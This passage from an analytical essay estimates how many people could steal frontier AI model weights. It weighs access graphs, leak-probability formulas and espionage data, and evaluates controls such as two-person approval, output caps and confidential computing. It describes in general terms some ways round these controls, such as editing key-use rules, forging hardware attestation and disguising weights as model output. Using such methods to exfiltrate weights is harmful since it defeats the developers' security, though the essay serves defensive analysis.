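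At a developer with 3,000 employees, 70% would be 2,100 people, almost certainly far more than can reach the weights. Many such paths require the user to steal a colleague's login from a shared computer, which the one-week rule might exclude, and a careful developer doesn't let control of the office directory give access to the machines that hold its models. But if control of the directory does give that access, a count of the people on the named list is nearly worthless.

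Paths in cloud systems seem to be shorter. Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2024), in *CloudLens*, analyzed the permissions of 14 companies that use Amazon's cloud. Their graph includes rights that let a user add further rights, like those of the identity administrators in the worked example. Even without administrators, whose accounts are obviously dangerous, they found 507 ordinary users whose accounts an attacker could use to delete, encrypt or steal data, or do other serious damage. At three companies, an ordinary user could gain elevated privileges.

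Most of the attacks took two or three steps, and one of those was just choosing which account to take over. The users typically had the dangerous permission already, and nobody had noticed. The true number may be higher than 507, because the analysis ran out of memory on some of the larger companies and the researchers had to analyze them in parts.

One of their results shows that such counts can mislead. At one company, many users seemed able to steal sensitive data, but the researchers found that the data was artificial and that the company had given almost everyone access to it for software development. An AI developer's graph could similarly include 200 people with access to a file called "weights" that contained random numbers for testing.

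Programs also often have more access than they need. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs only when something triggers them. It found that 47.7% had permissions they didn't need, and 18.8% had unnecessary permissions that could let them gain more. If somebody once gave a small image-resizing script permission to read every file in the company's storage, the script's whole team could count as having access to the weights.

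### What the graph misses

**Unknown software flaws** don't appear as arrows in the graph. If the storage system has an undiscovered flaw that lets any user read any file, everyone with an account can reach the weights. Analysts can draw arrows for known flaws that haven't been fixed. For unknown ones, they can only note which systems would expose the weights if they failed.

The databases that software uses to draw these graphs rarely include physical access. A permission system doesn't record that a technician can open a server, or that a cleaner passes the safe containing the emergency password. An analyst can add these people by hand, using a junction for attacks that need both a technician and a hardware specialist. But those arrows depend on someone's judgment of how hard the attack is, as the rough estimates for cloud providers' staff did.

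**Informal influence** can let one person do what is meant to require two. In the worked example, 30 engineers need a colleague's approval before they can run code beside the weights. If each of them has a friend who approves everything without reading it, all 30 can in effect act alone, and the number of people who can do so rises from 16 to 46 although no permission has changed. An executive's orders could have the same effect.

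**Permissions change daily**, so any single graph goes out of date. When an administrator logs in to an ordinary desktop computer to fix something, whoever controls that computer can briefly use the administrator's account. The graph's arrow from the computer to the account disappears when the administrator logs out. Dunagan and colleagues ignored the time of each login and kept every arrow, assuming that people repeat their habits.

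Software accounts can be even harder to rate because their permissions can change repeatedly. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) describes an account that has read-only access today but has repeatedly gained and lost full control. A one-day audit would rate it harmless. Parisel argues that the account should be rated by the most powerful state it regularly returns to, and found recurring patterns of this kind in a large company's Microsoft cloud records.

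The same applies to people's jobs, though they change more slowly. A backup operator who kept an encrypted copy in January and became a key holder in June could then decrypt it alone, although a graph of access on any single day would show this person as needing someone else to do so. A count for a year should therefore combine everything each person could reach during that year.

A complete access graph would be very useful to a thief. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organization in detail because such data are "a map for how to compromise these machines". A developer would have to protect its graph almost as carefully as the weights.

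## How much does the count change the estimated chance of a leak?

A developer with a complete access graph could count the people who can take the weights alone and those who need a partner. To estimate the chance of a leak, it would also need to know how likely each person is to cause one. People who argue about headcounts often don't state that probability, although it matters at least as much as the headcount.

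### The formula and its assumptions

Let p be the chance that one person with access causes a leak within a year, whether by stealing the weights, making a mistake or losing an account to a hacker. The chance that this person causes no leak is 1 − p. If N people have access, the chance that none of them causes a leak is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. So:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

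The formula is correct if everyone has the same p, each person's behavior is independent of everyone else's, and each person can act alone. Real access holders meet none of these conditions exactly, but the formula is a reasonable place to start.

In the dispute over Anthropic's policy, the rival headcounts were 50 to 100 and 2,000 to 3,000. The table uses the midpoints, 75 and 2,500. Both values of p are illustrative, as are any others below without a named source.

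| Yearly chance per person | 75 people | 2,500 people | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) | 0.075% | 2.5% | 33-fold |
| 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7% | 71% | 19-fold |

In the first row, the chance of a leak is almost exactly N × p, so 33 times as many people means 33 times the risk. In the second row, 2,500 people would cause an average of 1.25 leaks a year. But some years would have two or three and others none, and a second leak of the same model adds little to the first. The chance therefore levels off as it approaches 100%, so the headcount makes less relative difference.

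The choice of p affects the estimate more than the headcount does here. Going from the first row to the second raises the estimated chance of a leak with 75 people 49-fold.

### Why p and N have to match

Nobody has good data on p. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. (It presumably doesn't count the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as thefts, since both developers had handed out copies.)

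A record with no known thefts puts a rough upper limit on the risk. If five developers each had a yearly chance of theft above 18%, the chance of no thefts in three years (15 developer-years) would be less than 5%. This assumes that any theft would have become public, which is doubtful if a spy did it.

If that 18% is divided among the people with access, p can be at most about 0.27% with 75 people at each developer, or about 0.008% with 2,500. Putting either p back into the formula with its own headcount gives 18% again, because the headcount cancels out.

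So anyone who estimates p from developers' own history can define "access" broadly or narrowly without changing the result. A wider count raises the estimate only if p stays the same while N grows, and that assumption needs a justification. One good justification would be that the old estimate left out a route. For example, if it covered only theft by researchers, it would be right to add administrators, but with a separate p.

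The most common mistake is to take p from one group and N from another, which is easy to do with espionage statistics. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, lists 67 Americans who began espionage-related offenses between 1990 and 2015. The Federation of American Scientists put the number of people with security clearances at about 4.5 million in 2015. Dividing 67 by 26 years and then by 4.5 million gives a yearly rate of about six in ten million.

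That rate is too high because 29 of the 67 people held no clearance when they started, so they are counted in the numerator but not the denominator. Excluding them and one person whose status is unknown lowers the rate to about three in ten million. For 75 researchers, this would mean a 0.0024% chance of a leak per year, or one in 42,000.

That number is not credible, because it includes only spies who got caught and averages over millions of cleared people, many of whom never handle anything a foreign government would pay much for. Everyone on a short list of researchers works with a file that Gekker and colleagues describe as potentially worth billions, so a rate for all cleared staff is a poor guide to the risk in that group.

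The opposite mistake is to overstate the risk by giving everyone the same p. If a listed researcher has a p of 0.001, applying that p to 2,000 cloud technicians gives an 86% chance of a leak each year. This is too high because few of the technicians could extract the file, which the researcher can simply open.

### Thirty thousand conspirators at the NSA

A well-known attempt to measure p comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which examined how long supposed conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure, could stay secret. Grimes assumed that a leak by any one conspirator would expose the whole scheme. In his model, the expected number of leaks per year is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, the same expression as above, and the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e<sup>−t × that number</sup>.

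To find p, Grimes used three scandals that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. One was PRISM, the NSA surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. A 50% chance over six years corresponds to 0.116 expected leaks per year. Spread over 30,000 people, that gives a p of 0.00000409, or about four in a million.

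The 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff. Grimes acknowledged that far fewer people would have known about the program. He chose the largest plausible N because it gives the smallest p, which is the assumption most favorable to the conspirators. If their secret would come out even with such a low p, his argument against large conspiracies would hold.

For model weights, the same generosity produces false comfort. Suppose only the NSA's 1,000 or so system administrators could have leaked what Snowden did. Then p would be 0.000123, which is 30 times higher. Both versions describe the same agency and the same leak:

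| | N = 1,000 | N = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.000123 (from administrators) | **11.6%** | 97% |
| p = 0.00000409 (from all staff) | 0.4% | **11.6%** |

The bold figures, which each combine a p and an N from the same count, agree with each other. The other two mix counts, and one is 28 times too low while the other is more than eight times too high. Applying Grimes's rate of four in a million to 75 researchers gives a yearly risk of 0.03%, whereas the administrators' rate gives 0.9%.

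His other two cases have the same problem. For the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, he counted all 6,700 current officers of the Public Health Service. For the FBI scandal over unreliable forensic evidence, he counted 500 forensic staff and got a p of 0.000245, about 60 times the NSA figure. Counting only the 28 agents who did the hair analysis at the center of that scandal would raise p to 0.0044, about a thousand times the NSA figure.

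Hagen's main complaint in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) is that the number of people in a position to discover a secret has little to do with the size of the institution that keeps it. He suggests that a faked moon landing might have required only a few hundred people to know the truth, whereas Grimes used NASA's peak employment of 411,000 as his count.

Hagen also objects that Grimes studied only conspiracies that came to light, so his p may be too high. The inflated headcounts make it too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Hagen also disputes that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. Other insiders, including an AT&T technician in 2006, had talked about NSA surveillance without much effect before Snowden provided documents to prove it. This objection has less force for weights, because a stolen model works whether or not anyone believes the thief.

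The formula is also mathematically wrong when the number of conspirators changes over time, as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website. Some of Grimes's curves showed the chance that a conspiracy had already been exposed falling over time, which is impossible. Another commenter, Martin Robbins, added that three cases with such different values couldn't support a general p. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

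In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the error by adding up the risk from each moment instead of using the final headcount for the whole period. His main results didn't change because they had assumed a constant number of people. An AI developer should add up the risk in the same way. If 60 people have access for the first half of a year and 160 for the second, the right N for that year is the average, 110.

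Even after the correction, the model never allows more than one expected leak per unit of time, however many people know the secret, because 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> can't exceed 1. With p measured per year, 2.1 million conspirators would need 36 weeks to reach a 50% chance of exposure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) converted essentially the same p to a weekly rate and got five weeks for 2.1 million telecom workers. The model isn't reliable for such large groups, because its result depends on whether time is counted in weeks or years. The problem hardly matters for a few thousand people with a p this small, and the simple leakage formula avoids it.

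Grimes's figure of four in a million is therefore a poor estimate of how likely a person with access to model weights is to leak them. His work is more useful for showing that p can vary a thousandfold depending on which people are counted.

### Counting people by how much risk they add

A **weighted count** accounts for differences in people's chances of causing a leak by weighting each person relative to a listed researcher. Someone with a tenth of the researcher's chance counts as a tenth of a person. The sum of the weights replaces N in the formula, and this substitution is accurate as long as p is small.

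| Group | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed researchers | 75 | 1 | 75 |
| Administrators | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Cloud staff | 2,000 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Supplier staff | 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 |
| **Total** | **12,275** | | **205** |

The headcount is 164 times the number of researchers, but the weighted count is 2.7 times that number. If a researcher's p is 0.0005, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 3.7% for the researchers alone to 9.7% for the weighted count of everyone with access. Counting all 12,275 people at full weight would give 99.8%.

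The 200 administrators, who are less than 2% of the people, add the most to the estimated chance of a leak. A developer with time to investigate only one group beyond the researchers should probably choose the administrators.

Each weight combines the estimated chance that the person attempts a leak or is hacked with the estimated chance that this produces a usable copy. A cloud technician may be as corruptible as a researcher and still get a weight of 0.01, because only one in a hundred of the technician's attempts would work. Some administrators should perhaps have a weight above 1, since they can copy the file while many researchers face output limits.

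A group's weight is also an average. If ten of a supplier's 10,000 employees could each slip code into a release, and they have a weight of 1 while the rest have a weight of zero, the total is ten, the same as for 10,000 people with a weight of 0.001. If the supplier doubles its staff without adding to those ten, the average weight should fall to 0.0005 so that the total stays at ten.

The weights in the example are guesses, so it's worth checking how much depends on them:

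| Change to the example | Weighted count | Share from cloud and supplier staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 15% |
| Both outer weights ten times lower | 178 | 2% |
| Supplier weight ten times higher | 295 | 41% |
| Cloud weight ten times higher | 385 | 55% |
| Both outer weights ten times higher | 475 | 63% |
| Everyone has a weight of 1 | 12,275 | 98% |

The two outer groups contribute more than half of the total once their weights are about six times higher than in the example. Experts disagree about those weights by far more than that, as Habryka and the defenders of Amazon's Nitro system did.

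When experts disagree this much, the pessimistic view can determine most of the result even if it is probably wrong. If there is a 90% chance that the right weight for cloud staff is 0.001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.5, the average is 0.051. The 2,000 cloud staff then contribute about 102 to the weighted count, more than the researchers do. With only the more likely value, they would contribute 2. It would therefore be more useful to find out whether cloud staff can extract the model's weights than whether they number 2,000 or 3,000.

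### When a theft takes two people

A weight assigned to each person can't represent a backup operator who is harmless alone but dangerous with a key holder. In the access graph's worked example, 16 people could act alone and another 58 needed one partner, in 510 possible pairs. If each person's chance of turning bad in a year (p) is 0.001, the 16 have a combined chance of 1.6% a year. If the two members of a pair turn bad independently, the chance that both do is one in a million (0.001 × 0.001), and all 510 pairs together add about 0.05 percentage points.

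That calculation covers only cases in which two people happen to turn bad in the same year. The almost negligible risk it gives for pairs is probably too low, because a thief who needs a partner will usually look for one.

Suppose each of the 58 has the same 0.001 chance of deciding to steal the weights, and that anyone who does asks one suitable colleague for help. If the colleague agrees one time in ten, the pairs add about 0.6% (58 × 0.001 × 0.1) to the estimated chance of a leak, which is more than ten times the independent estimate. If the colleague agrees half the time, the pairs add 2.9%, more than the people who can act alone. Half of colleagues might agree if the request is to approve a code change that looks routine, though that rate seems absurd if they are knowingly helping with a crime.

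Of the 62 offenders in Herbig's full study who held no clearance when they began, 21 had an accomplice with access to secrets. Of the 27 people recruited since 1990, 11 were recruited by a friend or relative. Marta Rita Velazquez, a Cuban agent, befriended Ana Belen Montes in graduate school and recruited her. Montes became the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for 17 years. An estimate that treated the two women's chances of spying as independent would have left out the main reason Montes became a spy.

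People can be linked by things other than recruitment. Two engineers who approve each other's code may share a manager whose orders neither of them questions. An intruder may also take over two people's accounts, for example because both saved their passwords on the same server. The intruder can then give both approvals that a two-person rule requires, although neither employee has done anything wrong.

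These links have the opposite effect on people who can act alone. If one phishing campaign tends to catch ten of them at once, the leaks cluster in a few bad years and most years have none. For the same average p, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is then lower than the formula gives. Assuming independence therefore tends to overstate the risk from a long list of people who can act alone and understate the risk from pairs.

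### Does a wider count raise the risk by orders of magnitude?

Going from 75 people to 2,500 multiplies a small risk by 33 if the additional people are as likely to cause a leak as the original 75. For the risk to rise tenfold, the weighted count would have to reach 750, so the 2,425 additional people would have to be, on average, 28% as likely to cause a leak as a listed researcher. That's plausible for administrators and engineers inside the company, but hard to believe for data center technicians.

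Doubling the estimated risk takes an average weight of only 0.03 for people outside the named list. A wider count could therefore reasonably double or triple an estimate based on that list. Anyone who claims a rise of several orders of magnitude should be able to explain why people outside the list are nearly as dangerous as those on it.

One reply is that headcounts hardly matter against the most serious attackers. A determined state looks for the easiest way in rather than waiting for one of 2,500 people to decide to leak the weights, and adding 2,000 people who are harder to exploit doesn't make that way any easier.

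Whether this is right depends on how the state tries to get the weights. If one person in a thousand would agree to sell them, a spy agency that can approach only ten people a year without getting caught, and has no idea who is willing, has about a 1% chance of success a year whether 75 people have access or 2,500. If the agency could somehow tell who was willing, it would need only one such person to exist, and the chance of that is 7% among 75 people and 92% among 2,500.

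Real agencies are somewhere in between, and willing people often come to them. Richards Heuer wrote in a guide for US government security staff that about 75% of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage over 20 years had either volunteered or been recruited by a close friend who had. He explained that foreign services have difficulty finding willing sellers. In Herbig's group from 1990 onward, foreign services recruited only 16 of the 67. The two sources probably share some cases, and both miss spies who were never caught, who may well include the most professionally recruited. Still, they suggest that a larger pool of people with access gives a patient state more volunteers.

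A state can also place its own people among those with access. Cuban intelligence recruited Walter Kendall Myers first and then told him to find a job in Washington with access to secrets. Gekker and colleagues warn that states are now seeking access to American AI technology through remote job applications that use stolen identities and AI-generated photos. The relevant count for this tactic is the number of jobs with access that a stranger could apply for, which may be much smaller than the number of people who hold such jobs.

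Headcount matters least when a state breaks in through an unknown software flaw and needs nobody's account. One can add this to the formula as a separate yearly chance, q, that doesn't depend on the number of people:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

If a state has a 20% chance of getting in on its own (q) and each insider has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak each year (p), the estimated chance of a leak is 20.1% with 75 insiders and 22.0% with 2,500. The reply about determined states is therefore correct if insiders are very trustworthy and the software is weak. If p is 1 in 2,000, the wider count more than triples the estimate, from 23% to 77%.

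## Which controls reduce the number of people who can take the weights?

A developer can give fewer people access, but most of those who have it need the model for their work. It can also change what their access lets them do. A control may remove people from the count because they could no longer take the weights, even with a partner. It may keep them in the count but make them count for less, because a theft would take longer or need an accomplice. Or it may shift trust from one group to another, so that the first leaves the count and the second joins it.

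### Three ways to let researchers work

At Level 3, RAND would deny even authorized researchers ordinary read access, because anyone who can read the weights can easily copy them. RAND suggests three replacements for this access.

**Reviewed functions** are code that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Customers' text queries and the two-function interface for fine-tuning can both work this way. Reviewers also have to look for indirect leaks. For example, researchers often want to score a model with their own formula, but RAND warns that if a function accepts any formula and returns the score, an engineer could use it to extract the weights. If the review is good, researchers with only this kind of access no longer count among the people who can take the weights. People who can change the functions still do, so RAND wants edits to this code to have the same protections as access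 to the weights.

**Capped output** lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights. They upload code and data through one connection and get results through another that releases very little data. They still count as access holders, but each counts for much less.

**An isolated network**, the sealed room described earlier, lets engineers read everything but take almost nothing out. It can exclude more people than any other control, because remote administrators and hackers with stolen passwords can't connect to the machines. But it adds guards and the technicians who service the computers to the count. RAND considers the approach promising for the most flexible work but costly and hard to scale. For Level 4, RAND calls for enough guarding that neither one person nor two people together can physically reach the machines without further approval.

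### What a cap lets through

RAND's example limits differ greatly in how much they would let out. The table applies them to a 1-terabyte model. The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that at most a tenth of the file is useful.

| Limit | Output per year | Time to remove 1 TB | Time to remove 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| 1% of the file per year | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
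| 5% of the file per year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 researchers at 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

The personal quotas are by far the loosest. RAND suggests them as a way to apply the 1% limit, but for a model this size they would allow 60% of the file to leave in a year. To stay within 1%, each of the 50 researchers could have only about 17 megabytes a month, which is enough for charts and test scores but not for large recordings of the network's internal activity.

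Even under the loose quota, removing 100 gigabytes within a year would take nine researchers working together, whereas one could do it alone without a quota.

RAND advises putting a hard limit on how many accounts get a quota. This makes sense because, although fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, a hacker might take over many of their accounts. RAND also warns that caps may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous, since a thief could remove a small file quickly.

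If software enforces the cap, anyone who can change that software can raise the cap and belongs in the count. At Level 4, RAND calls for hardware to enforce it, for instance cables with limited data capacity. A thief would then have to get someone into the building to replace a cable.

### Approval from a second person

By May 2025, Anthropic had implemented a rule it planned in 2024. Staff get only temporary access to the weights and need a colleague's approval each time. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), this makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights.

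In the earlier worked example, 12 listed readers and four identity administrators could each take the weights alone. If each reader now needs another reader's approval, the number of people who can act alone falls from 16 to four, and the 12 readers form 66 possible pairs. The total number of people who can take the weights alone or with one partner stays at 74, so each reader counts for less but is still included.

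When access needs a second person's approval, how much less each person with read access counts toward the total depends on what the approver checks. An engineer who wants to steal the weights can ask for access to fix a real fault, and an honest colleague may approve. If half of such requests succeed, each person with read access still counts as 0.5. Approvers can judge a request better when they see exactly what will happen. RAND's approval rule for copying the full weights helps by fixing the number of copies in advance.

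The rule also has to cover the system that enforces it. An administrator who maintains the permission system gains little by adding himself to the right group if he still needs an approver, but he can act alone if he can appoint the approvers. RAND warns about "force submit" buttons, which let someone push a code change through without a review, and about files that people can reach without using the normal tools. Anthropic evidently had some exceptions and bypasses, since its 2025 report listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps.

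Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some code changes and assigns critical parts of the code to particular teams. It expects partners that host its models to have more than one person review code and to control who can approve access. If partners comply, their engineers count for less in a tally of people who can take the weights, though Anthropic relies partly on the partners to apply the rules.

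An intruder who has taken over two employees' computers can propose a change on one and approve it on the other. At Level 4, RAND would delay changes to the weight interface by at least 24 hours so that other staff could notice a malicious one. The delay would do little if the change looked routine.

### What temporary access does

Granting access only temporarily hardly reduces the number of people who could get the weights over a year, but it can greatly reduce the time in which a stolen login is useful. An engineer who gets two hours of access ten times a year has it for 20 of 8,760 hours, or about 0.2% of the year. A hacker who can use that engineer's login only briefly, at a random moment, will almost certainly be unable to reach the weights.

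A patient hacker can wait for the engineer's next request or make one in the engineer's name. The LastPass attacker had 34 days, and an engineer with ten sessions a year would probably have had one in that time. Multiplying the engineer's weight in the count by 0.002 would therefore be wrong. The reduction is large for a careless mistake or a briefly stolen login, but small for a deliberate insider or an intruder who stays in the system.

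Anthropic and OpenAI, which has similar rules, do not appear to have published how often approvers refuse a request. Knowing the refusal rate would help outsiders estimate how much the rule achieves.

### Limits on data leaving the building

In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and more experimental than its other controls. It hoped eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had broken most of its other defenses could hardly remove the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits had already forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

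By February 2026, Anthropic claimed only that its data limits made large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable". It didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how much they would slow a theft. It had also added technical rules to stop anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter, such as an engineer's private account.

With limits of this kind, anyone who would have to send the file over the network counts for less, whether or not the developer knows about them. This includes hackers, suppliers whose code runs beside the model weights, and AI agents. The limits don't stop a technician from carrying out a backup drive.

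Limits on outgoing data also work much better for research than for a public service. Suppose a site serves customers with a 1.5-terabyte model and applies RAND's Level 4 limit, 5% of the model's size a year, to all outgoing data. The site could send 75 gigabytes a year, or about 600 tokens a second at four bytes each, which would support perhaps a dozen conversations at a time. A large site that produced a million tokens a second would need a limit nearly 1,700 times higher, and a thief who could use all of it could take a tenth of the model in about ten hours.

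A developer could give each server its own copy and limit, but a busy server might still exceed 600 tokens a second. The developer could also inspect the traffic's contents. RAND suggests watching for large amounts of output that isn't readable text, but a clever thief would then try to disguise the weights as answers.

This may explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, since each side could be right about different servers. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it.

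Another advantage of limits built into hardware is that a software flaw can't remove them, which matters more as AI gets better at finding such flaws. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's commentary, judges that concern about AI hacking was the biggest driver of changes in Anthropic's report, including those to its appendix on weight security.

### How confidential computing works

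Output limits don't stop a cloud provider's administrator from reading the memory of a rented server, but confidential computing is meant to. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how it could protect a model's weights. (Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.) The process has four steps:

1. **The developer encrypts the weights** before sending them to the cloud.
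2. **The server starts an approved program in a protected area.** The processor encrypts this area's memory and blocks even the operating system from reading it. It also turns off the debugging tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running program.
3. **The hardware proves which program is running.** It computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key built on the chip maker's authority. This proof is called attestation.
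4. **A key service checks the proof and releases the key.** It encrypts the key so that only the program in the protected area can read it. The program then decrypts the weights and answers customers' questions.

The AI accelerator needs protection too. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected area and can receive the weights encrypted. With others, the processor sends the weights over an unencrypted connection, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say is "not airtight".

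If confidential computing works as intended, an administrator of the host software can still switch the server off but can't read the weights. For a developer with five hosts, by a rough estimate, up to 50 host engineers might each be able to take the weights alone if none of the hosts restricts them as Amazon says Nitro does. Confidential computing could remove nearly all of them from the count.

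### Whom the developer has to trust instead

The weights are readable inside the protected area, so someone who controls what runs there or who gets the key can still take them.

| Group | On an ordinary rented server | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Host software administrators | Can read the memory | Can't, unless they find a flaw |
| Authors of the program that runs the model | Can make it send the weights out | Still can, if reviewers approve or miss the change |
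| People who control the key rules | Need to get the encrypted file as well | The same, but they can now approve a program of their own |
| The chip maker | Could hide malicious code in a driver | Could also vouch for a fake machine |
| Technicians working with hardware specialists | Can attack a running machine | May still be able to |

Many of these people were already in the count, since the people who write the serving software could always reach the weights. More now depends on them, because the developer has to be sure that the approved program does nothing except run the model. That is difficult if the program includes large libraries such as PyTorch, because a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

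The owners of the build system matter because they could insert code into the program unnoticed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that several parties build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results. The comparison would reveal code inserted by a dishonest builder at one company, but not malicious code in the shared source.

Perhaps the easiest control to overlook is the limit on who can change the rules for using the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon, finds the encrypted weights, edits the rule for who may use the key, and decrypts the weights without breaking into the protected area. If the key service still accepts a retired version of a program with a known flaw, an attacker can also start that version and exploit it.

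If a developer keeps its decryption keys in the cloud provider's key service, the provider's staff could in principle get around the rules and decrypt the weights. A developer that adopts confidential computing to avoid trusting the provider would therefore still be trusting it with the key. The developer could keep the keys on its own machines, but it would then have to build a secure key service, which is hard. RAND's condition for Level 4 is stricter than either arrangement because it requires the key to be generated and stored only inside the protected area.

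### Physical attacks on the protected hardware

Confidential computing is much better at stopping administrators than at stopping people with physical access to the machine. RAND's conditions include protection against physical attacks, which confidential computing on AI accelerators didn't offer in 2024.

Later research showed that the processors beside them are also vulnerable. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) on protected areas in Intel or AMD processors. In each, they placed a fairly cheap device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secrets that the encryption should have protected. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop this kind of attack.

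WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered the keys that processors use to sign proof that they are protected hardware. A thief with such a signing key could make an unprotected computer look protected, and a key service that checked only the signature would send that computer the key to the weights. The thief could take the signing key from a processor they had bought, without touching the developer's servers. A careful developer would therefore accept proofs only from processors it knows are in its hosts' data centers, so the count must again include the people with access to those processors.

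These findings support Habryka's claim that a competent team with physical access could defeat most protections. They are weaker evidence about how easily such a team could take a whole frontier model, because the researchers worked undisturbed on their own machines and sought small secrets rather than terabytes of data.

### Do frontier developers use it?

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, though it was not yet ready for everyday use. Early versions had little memory and needed specially written software. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that newer versions can protect a whole virtual machine running ordinary programs, and that Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent out such machines.

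Most available products are meant to protect customers' questions. Google Cloud provides software that checks a server's proof before sending it an encrypted question. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the Canadian AI developer's own service, in which the cloud operator can't read the machine's memory and a separate service run by Intel checks the proof. A system can protect questions without protecting weights, or the reverse. If the developer also encrypts the weights until they are inside the protected area, a thief has to break the same defenses to get either.

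Outsiders can't easily check the best-known systems. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, notes that Google's Private AI Compute is closed, with no copy of the program released for inspection, and that Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs gave only a general design that nobody could install and run.

Anthropic listed ten weight controls in February 2026, and confidential computing was not among them. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company was then considering a study of whether it could use the technology throughout a model's development, but it chose two other projects in April. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says Anthropic is probably building a confidential computing system for its customers, and gives a roughly 70% chance that both Anthropic and OpenAI will launch one by mid-2027. Confidential computing isn't a reason to exclude cloud administrators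 from an estimate until a developer discloses that its main models run on it.

### What the controls cost, and whether short lists are better

Strict controls slow research. For example, the popular debugging and interpretability software mentioned earlier doesn't fit any of RAND's three restricted interfaces. A security review before each sensitive action can cause long delays. Among the measures for Levels 4 and 5, the experts disagreed most about those that would most harm productivity and collaboration.

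Anthropic has been trying to measure this cost. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed the first phase of its study so staff could work on more urgent security improvements. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built prototype environments and was running work in them to measure the loss in productivity. It hasn't published how much slower the work was. It planned to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future", but had put less effort into the physical security these environments would need.

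Experts disagree over whether to cut the list to the low tens because of the burden that controls impose. RAND argues that better interfaces can ease much of this conflict by letting researchers use the model without being able to copy its weights.

A restricted interface can reduce the weighted count more than a shorter access list does. Suppose 100 researchers can read the weights freely. Cutting the list to 20 reduces the weighted count from 100 to 20, but 80 people can no longer do part of their work. If the company instead gives all 100 a restricted interface that cuts each one's chance of causing a leak to a twentieth, they count as five people, and the six engineers who maintain the interface bring the total to 11. The interface is safer than the short list if it makes each researcher at least about seven times less likely to cause a leak. If it only halves the chance, the total is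 56, and the short list is safer.

Neither method restricts people who reach the weights by another route. In the worked example with 74 people, a perfect interface for the 12 listed readers would still leave 62 people who can reach the weights, including the four identity administrators who can still act alone.
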